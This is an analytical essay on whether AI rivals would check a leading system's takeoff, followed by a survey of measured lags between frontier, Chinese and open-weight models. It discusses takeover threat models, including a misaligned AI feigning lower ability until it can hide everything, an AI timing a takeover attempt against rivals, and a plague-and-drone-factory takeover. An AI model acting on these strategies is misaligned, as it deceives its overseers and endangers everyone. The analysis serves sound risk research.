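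One of Yudkowsky's main comparisons is with a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one, so that one neutron becomes k^n neutrons after n rounds. After 10,000 rounds, about one neutron in 22,000 is left if k is 0.999, while each neutron has become about 22,000 if k is 1.001. Adding uranium a little at a time raises k smoothly, but the reaction goes from dying out to growing without limit as soon as k passes 1.

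Yudkowsky thinks that AI improving AI could have a threshold of ability. Below it, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size and progress dies out, while slightly above it each leads to more than one and progress accelerates. A rival just below the threshold could then have 95% of the leader's technology and almost none of its power. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, and grants that a nearly critical pile existed before the first critical one, but only about an hour before.

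He and Nate Soares use the same comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledge that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, has grown roughly exponentially for several years, but they reply that smooth growth in a quantity does not guarantee tame results.

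A misaligned AI's incentives could also change at a threshold. If it can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, it has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it. That reason disappears once it can hide everything. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be less able than it is for a year, so observers would see disappointing progress and then a catastrophe.

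This makes the leader's share of the economy a poor guide to the danger. A critic of Christiano's economic argument imagined a universe in which the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world. Nobody there should be reassured that the collider cost only a tiny fraction of world output. The comparison is fair if such a threshold exists, but it gives no reason to think one does.

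### Several superintelligences

Yudkowsky would not expect people to survive even if several AIs crossed the threshold together. He has argued that many equally capable AIs with different goals would not be enough to protect humanity, partly because they might cooperate closely enough to act as one.

His argument doesn't depend entirely on cooperation. A balance of power protects the parties that have some of the power. If five superintelligences hold one another in check and none of them cares about people, each has a reason to protect its own resources from the others, but not ours. The crowded-world argument therefore needs at least one near-peer that wants people to survive, or people who control a near-peer well enough to use it.

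Yudkowsky and Soares think developers do not know how to build an aligned AI. Someone who rejects that claim can accept everything they say about thresholds and still expect rival AIs to help people. If half of a misaligned AI's near-peers were aligned, it would have to defeat or bargain with them, and people might do quite well out of the bargain.

### A lower bar than domination

Near-peers might prevent any AI from taking over the world and still fail to prevent a disaster. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a lower standard called a "major strategic advantage". An AI has one if it could cause a global catastrophe, meaning serious damage worldwide and ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroyed both humanity and itself would never have dominated the world, but it would still have caused a catastrophe.

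Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that even domination may not require great general intelligence. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one important skill may be enough. In his example, an AI becomes better at making biological weapons than the world is at defending against them, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases several plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned human facilities.

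He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that defenders have to succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once. Schneier also thinks society usually wins, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. Whether AI changes that is an open question.

If an AI wants to survive its own attack but depends on power stations that people run, it must be able to replace those people, which is much harder than killing them. A commenter on Sotala's essay noted that this obstacle will shrink as infrastructure becomes more automated. Domination may be harder still, since according to the EA Forum it might require safety from every existing and future attack. A major strategic advantage requires neither the ability to replace people nor safety from every attack.

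To prevent a takeover, near-peers must be able to stop the strongest system before its gains become irreversible, but to prevent a catastrophe, they must stop every system capable of causing one, including systems far behind the leader. Sotala says in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter behind his 2018 summary, that the necessary capabilities could appear anywhere between today's narrow AI and superintelligence. Adding near-peers to restrain the leader also adds systems that must be restrained. If 100 systems had these capabilities and each had an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63%.

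Competition could also make each AI act sooner. An AI without rivals can wait until it is almost sure to succeed, but if it has rivals, one of them may act first. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of taking over today, and that this rises by ten percentage points a month until it reaches 90%. Without rivals, it should wait eight months. Now add one rival with a 30% chance each month of acting first and ruining the plan. Waiting one month gives the AI a 14% chance, waiting two months gives 14.7%, and waiting three gives 13.7%, so it should act after two months. With five such rivals, waiting even one month cuts its chance from 10% to about 3%, so it should act at once.

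Bostrom observed that a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, but that an AI might well accept such odds. If six AIs each attempt a takeover today with a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. In this example, a single AI that was free to wait would have had a 90% chance. The crowd nearly halves the risk of a takeover, which fits the crowded-world argument, but people face six attacks instead of one, and a failed attack might still kill millions.

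Sotala adds that such disasters could disrupt institutions and make it harder to plan ahead, so that the next AI to get out of control does even more damage. None of this refutes the crowded-world argument, whose conclusion is only that no single AI can take over, but people could accept that conclusion and still have a great deal to worry about.

### Rivals cross the threshold too

The best answer to the threshold view is that a rival one month behind will cross the threshold a month later. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a future in which AI improves gradually until it is almost as capable as a person, then takes off very quickly. It suggests that Christiano would still not expect one winner, because the runners-up would have AI good enough to fight back and would soon match what the leader has now.

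The page also quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology. He finds it very implausible that humanity will face high-level AI before it has weaker AI that skilled people with ample resources could use decisively. That agrees with Christiano, but the weaker AI could give one group a decisive advantage, in which case the critical moment would come earlier.

Christiano has a more direct objection to the comparison with a nuclear pile. He argues that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, and he asked why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling still took a year. He expects an AI that can take off in a day to come years after one that could have taken off in a month. Yudkowsky answered that gradual change in a feedback loop doesn't give gradual results, and that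 an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month or an hour before one that is great at it.

Bostrom's model is closer to Christiano's view, since feedback begins slowly and the explosion comes well over a year after the crossover. But Bostrom assumes that people were already doubling the AI's ability every 18 months. A new method that nobody had tried on a large scale might improve far faster at first, because its developers could immediately give it a hundred times as much computing power. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often begin this way, just outside the areas that get most of the funding.

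Rivals might find it harder to follow such a project, but the lead still matters. A leader that needs two weeks to disable its rivals could do so with a one-month lead but not with a one-day lead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky show only that the necessary lead could be very short.

### Jumps and thresholds nobody can check

Christiano's side can also appeal to the history of technology. AI Impacts examined nearly forty technological trends and found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. It chose many of its cases because people had suggested them as likely jumps, so jumps this large are presumably rarer in technology as a whole.

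One of the ten discontinuities was the atomic bomb, which increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of previous progress. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, so whether the bomb was a discontinuity depends on what we measure, as Yudkowsky would expect. The study is good evidence that a leader is unlikely to leap far ahead on a measure that many people are trying to improve. It is much weaker evidence about thresholds, because a measure can rise smoothly past a threshold, as k does in a nuclear pile.

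Thresholds can also be easier to foresee than the analogy suggests. If a pile contains a steady source of neutrons and k is below 1, the number of neutrons settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source provides in each round. That is 10 times when k is 0.9, 100 times when it is 0.99, and 1,000 times when it is 0.999. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team measured this rise as they built the first pile in Chicago in 1942, and used it to predict when the pile would go critical.

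Nobody can make the equivalent measurement for AI, which is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Sytsma's parameter *a* plays a similar role in his model, and he had to base its range on rough assumptions. A misaligned AI that hid its abilities would make the measurement less reliable when it mattered most.

A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complained that the book gives the idea of an intelligence explosion two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. The reviewer stressed that better algorithms and more computing power have improved neural networks continuously and predictably for years, but conceded that an explosion could still happen. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that continuous progress does not rule out a threshold. The complaint about the missing defence is stronger, because the comparison with fission shows that smooth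 causes can have abrupt effects, but not that AI research is such a cause.

In 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that could be tested before the end of the world, and offered one about Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant. He thought its value might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. A view that allows for both outcomes may still be true, but steady progress would be only weak evidence against it, and a sudden jump only weak evidence for it.

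## How far behind the leader its rivals are

Many of the arguments so far depend on whether the leader is one month, six months or several years ahead. Researchers estimate this by giving AI models from different developers the same tests. In most of their results for 2026, the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies are closer to one another. But testers can compare only the models they have access to, and companies don't release everything they build.

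### Turning test scores into months

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Give the leader's and the rivals' models the same tests, and combine each model's results into one score.
2. Find the date on which the leader first reached a particular score.
3. Find the date on which a rival first matched it.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a Chinese model first outscored it in May 2024, so China was then 14 months behind.

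This works only for scores a rival has already matched. To find the lag on any given day, Epoch looks up when the leader was last at the level of the best rival available. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6. The best closed models last scored at or below that level on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. So Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. The lag then grows by a day for every day without a better open model.

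The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match, since each score is uncertain by several points. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average to six months. Noisier tests make the lag look shorter under the 5% rule, because an open model can count as level even when its score is lower.

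All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, whereas the lead time L is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if the rival keeps following the leader's path with the same delay. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar point using another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and we can't tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open model would reach that score.

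### The leading American companies

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The top place then changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch's analysis. The median stay was about seven weeks. The longest after GPT-4's was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

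Seven weeks isn't quite one company's lead over another, because a company can break its own record. Among the released models in Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro broke the record in April 2026 by beating OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro. The same table also shows gaps between companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, 2026 with a score of 156.2, a level that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, was about nine weeks behind the best models.

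The order of the companies is uncertain. Opus 4.7 scored less than half a point below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch's uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide. This helps the crowded-world argument because nobody can clearly tell the leader from its nearest rivals. If the leader is a company, and if released models are a fair guide to what companies have, several near-peers are at most about two months behind it.

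### Chinese and open-weight models

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch's index has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a lag ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures cover models released up to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch's later table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

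In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leader by three months on average. In its May 2026 comparison the lag was four months, and the average gap in scores had risen from about seven points to eight. This is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because changing the rule for when a model counts as matching the leader moves the lag by two months. Two differences help explain why the Chinese lag was seven months and the open-weight lag three, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. American companies such as Meta have also published open models, and the Chinese comparison counted a model as level only if it came within one point of the leader's score.

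Government institutes have run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, chosen so that the formula

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

fits the results as well as possible. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance at anything easier. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, then eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI had settled on its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure the more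 believable one.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results on 70 short computer security tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Taking over one of the networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks.

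Several groups, including CAISI (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026), tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, so we can see how much one model's lag depends on the choice of test.

| Test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | That model's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own view of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | April 2026 or later | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
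| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 months |

The developer's own estimate of the lag is the shortest, and the longest comes from the network tests, which most resemble a real attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not among the best cyber models of its time. DeepSeek's lag there was therefore longer than AISI's overall estimate of "4 to 7 months".

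AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed. Later measurements don't show it narrowing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 16, 2026 that puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index. In September, Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason from photographs about how to assemble half-built IKEA furniture.

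Late-2026 estimates of China's lag are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, as saying six to nine. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and the copying of its models.

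### Why some tests show almost no gap

Others think China has practically caught up. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index. On Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, the best American model had 1,503 points in March and the best Chinese one had 1,464.

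The percentage means very little because Arena's points work like chess ratings, where only the differences matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing the models. A difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small margin, but it could reflect a lag of one month or ten, depending on how quickly models gain points. The margin may also depend more on the questions people ask than on the models, because votes will split between two models that both answer an easy question well.

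The same thing happens on any test that the best models have nearly mastered. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. Businessweek also had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test distinguished the models by price but hardly by ability.

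CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how the gap opens up as the tests get harder:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Repairing published software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
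| Turning security flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21% | 41% | 57% |

Judging by the mathematics test alone, GLM-5.2 would seem to have overtaken Mythos Preview. PortBench also differs from the software repair test in that CAISI wrote it and has never published it. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the answers, but they can't tune it to problems they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months, close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek.

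Private tests can instead overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running the Chinese models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

### The skills that matter for a takeover

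An average over many subjects can hide a large gap in the one skill that decides a conflict. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was better than GLM-5.2 and close to the American models on many public rankings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the American models at attacking computers. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. The American models achieved this on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

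Kimi K3 did better in the 32-step network, where it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven out of ten. A defender would therefore have to take Kimi K3 seriously, even though it is well behind. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that any of these models could break into a well-guarded network.

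The Decoder suggests that distillation (training one model on another's answers) may explain the weakness. This is plausible because companies block most help with cyberattacks in the public versions of their models, so a rival that copies answers from those versions would learn much less about attacks than about mathematics or ordinary programming.

Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models by distillation. China's embassy has called such accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates the United States is about 6.5 months ahead. The institute estimates that the lead would be about 13 months without distillation, given how much more computing power the United States has.

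A rival that successfully copies the leader's models through distillation really is closer to the leader, so the narrower gap isn't a measurement error. But the rival can keep copying only while the leader sells access to its models. If the leader stopped, the rival's existing models would still work, but by the Institute for Progress's estimate, the rival would start falling further behind. A leader planning a takeover would have an obvious reason to stop selling access some time beforehand.

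### Models that companies keep to themselves

Every lag so far starts from the date on which testers could first use a model. The developer has it earlier, sometimes much earlier. If we call the time between having a model and releasing it the delay, then

actual lead = measured lag + leader's delay − rival's delay.

The lag between released models matches the real lag only if the leader and its rival keep new models to themselves for equally long. If a rival's released models are six months behind, but the leader holds each model back for four months and the rival for only one, the leader is nine months ahead. Outsiders seldom know either delay. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models because the leading companies don't always release their most capable systems. Its table lists an unreleased Google system for mathematical research, without a score.

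The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected partners. They used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The best models available to those without access were still on the old trend.

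A jump like this takes a long time to show up in the measured lag. AISI's four months for GLM-5.2 come from comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so nothing American companies did after February could change that number. If open models stayed four months behind the old trend, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after it appeared. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump.

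Even when a rival catches up, comparing public models may understate how far behind it was. Suppose an open model matches Mythos Preview in March 2027, and the first American model of that standard went on general sale in July 2026. The public lag would be eight months, although Anthropic had the ability at least 11 months before the open model did.

A company can also release a model but withhold some of the model's capabilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Anyone who tests the public version on cyber tasks will therefore underestimate what OpenAI's own staff can use. The British and American institutes avoided much of this problem in their joint assessment of Kimi K3 by having the companies' outer safeguards switched off on the American models, but this doesn't help with models that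 a company hasn't yet shown to anyone.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, tests of open-weight models will increasingly understate Chinese capabilities, which could partly offset the error from not counting unreleased American models. For now, the American companies seem to have more to hide, because they have a seven-month jump to withhold.

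Internal models are the ones that matter for the crowded-world argument, because a misaligned AI could act from inside the company that built it before any customer has used it. The system that has to stop it may be a rival's older product. Two companies whose public models are seven weeks apart could have internal models that are much closer together, or several months further apart.

### A lead of one to two years

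Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts the current American lead over China at several months or more. Anthropic would like the lead to be much longer, and the paper argues that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". To get there, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and stop them from distilling American models. China would then not match the models that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

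The company has an interest in this because the same policies would weaken competitors that are taking its customers. The founder of a San Francisco start-up told Businessweek that switching to a Chinese model for most of its work had cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000, and that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

The lower end of the range is still plausible. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that ending distillation would give the United States about 13 months, though nobody expects to end it completely. In that estimate, 16 times as much computing power, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months. If each further doubling added the same amount of time, a 24-month lead, the upper end of the range, would require about 170 times China's computing power, even with no distillation.

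Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a US lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that more is always better.

Anthropic's target is a lead for a country. American companies could be two years ahead of China and still only weeks ahead of one another, so a company trying to seize power would have as many close rivals as it has today. But those companies would all be subject to the same government, and if that government tried to seize power, its nearest foreign rival would be two years behind.

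## How fast capability doubles and what the lag is worth

The best Chinese and open-weight models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Whether that makes them near-peers depends on how much the leading models improve in that time. By most recent estimates, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months, so a rival four months behind can do tasks half as long. For that rival to be limited to tasks a tenth as long, the length would have to double about every five weeks.

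### Which measures can double

A measure has a doubling time only if "twice as much" means something on it. METR's time horizon qualifies because its unit is time. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, and if it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

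The Epoch Capabilities Index has no doubling time because, as with Arena's points, only the differences between scores matter. GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. But we can convert score differences into doublings of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to about one doubling. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out 14 months later, so by this rule its horizon was four doublings longer, or one doubling every three and a half months.

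Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which each further unit is the same improvement in ability. The objection applies to time horizons too, because moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take more or less extra ability than moving from one-month to two-month tasks. The ratios below are therefore ratios of task length, and they describe capability only as well as task length does.

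### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series. Part of the drop came from a new set of tasks, since the figure for models released since 2024 was 109 days on the previous set. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

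Most later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives about 129 days for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

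Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models were solving some of the hardest problems it had. Estimates below that level can also be very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 15 months of progress, so we can't tell from a single result like this whether a rival is four months behind. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable because the models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, according to METR's note on the measure's limitations (2026).

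Errors of this kind have less effect on a doubling time based on many models. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for noise in the human completion times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut removes about half a doubling. At the end of a two-year series, that would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 95 days, and a 60% cut would lengthen it to about 106.

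### What four months buys

The leader's time horizon is 2^(L/T) times its rival's, where L is the lag between them and T is the doubling time for task length. The table applies this formula to the lags, counting 30 days to the month.

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 6.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
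| 24 months | 270 | 64 | 13 |

The calculation assumes that a rival is as far behind on METR's tasks as it was on the tests used to measure the lag. We can check this roughly with Epoch's index. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones on the index by about eight points on average. At five points per doubling, the leader's horizon would be about three times the rival's, slightly above the table's figure for a four-month lag.

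These ratios support the crowded-world argument. Leading American companies two months apart are almost level, and if horizons double every four months, a rival eight months behind still has a quarter of the leader's horizon. The two-year lead that Anthropic would like the United States to have over China would be a much larger gap, even if progress never accelerates.

For a lag L to produce a given capability ratio, the doubling time T must be L ÷ log₂(ratio).

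| Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's | Doubling time needed with a four-month lag | With an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 days | 72 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 36 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 24 days |

Today's four-month doubling time would have to shrink by a factor of more than three for a four-month lag to mean a tenfold advantage, and by a factor of ten for a thousandfold advantage. This is only arithmetic, and it doesn't predict whether doubling times will become that short.

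In the software explosion that Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed, effective compute doubles about every nine days, or grows a millionfold in six months, so a four-month lag would be worth a factor of 10,000. That figure doesn't belong in the same table, because effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, while task horizon measures what the system can do. If the horizon doubles once for every two doublings of effective compute, a millionfold lead in effective compute gives a thousandfold lead in horizon. If it takes four doublings, the lead in horizon is only 32-fold. Nobody has observed how horizon changes with effective compute over anything close to a millionfold difference.

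### Whether the doublings are getting shorter

For doubling times to keep shrinking, AI has to improve AI research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips is fixed, so that the amount of research done each month is proportional to how efficient the software is. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

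2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the doubling time stays the same. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and progress slows down. If r is 2, each takes 29% less time.

Even when r is above 1, acceleration may build slowly. If the doubling time starts at six months, roughly the recent pace of software progress, it would take five doublings and about 17 months to fall below 36 days when r is 2. When r is 1.2, it would take 14 doublings and more than three and a half years. Full automation would probably speed up research immediately, though, which would shorten both periods.

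Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Their finding fits a small METR experiment in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had spent about $2,500 on each further 1% improvement. The two best AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, achieved about 1% and 1.5%. METR could not distinguish the earlier models' results from noise. But the experiment tested AI working alone, whereas companies mostly use AI to help human researchers.

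Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In September 2026 it still found no sustained twofold acceleration, although by its own measure Claude was leading 26% of its AI research work, up from less than 1% in February.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that doubling times may be shrinking. METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9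 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If we simply divide the extra speed in that proportion, then without AI's help Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

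One reason for caution is that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further weaknesses that METR acknowledges: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the other leading companies. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

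Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told investors it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, but still did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. METR suspects that the change came earlier, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models may plausibly have met the threshold by mid-July.

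If METR's central estimate of a twofold speedup is right and also applies to time horizons, a four-month doubling time becomes two months, and a four-month lag is worth a factor of 4 instead of 2. At the top of METR's range, a threefold speedup, the lag is worth a factor of 8. If the doubling time was 89 days before the speedup, the factors are 6.5 for a twofold speedup and 16 for a threefold one. A four-month lag could therefore give a tenfold advantage within METR's range, but not at its central estimate.

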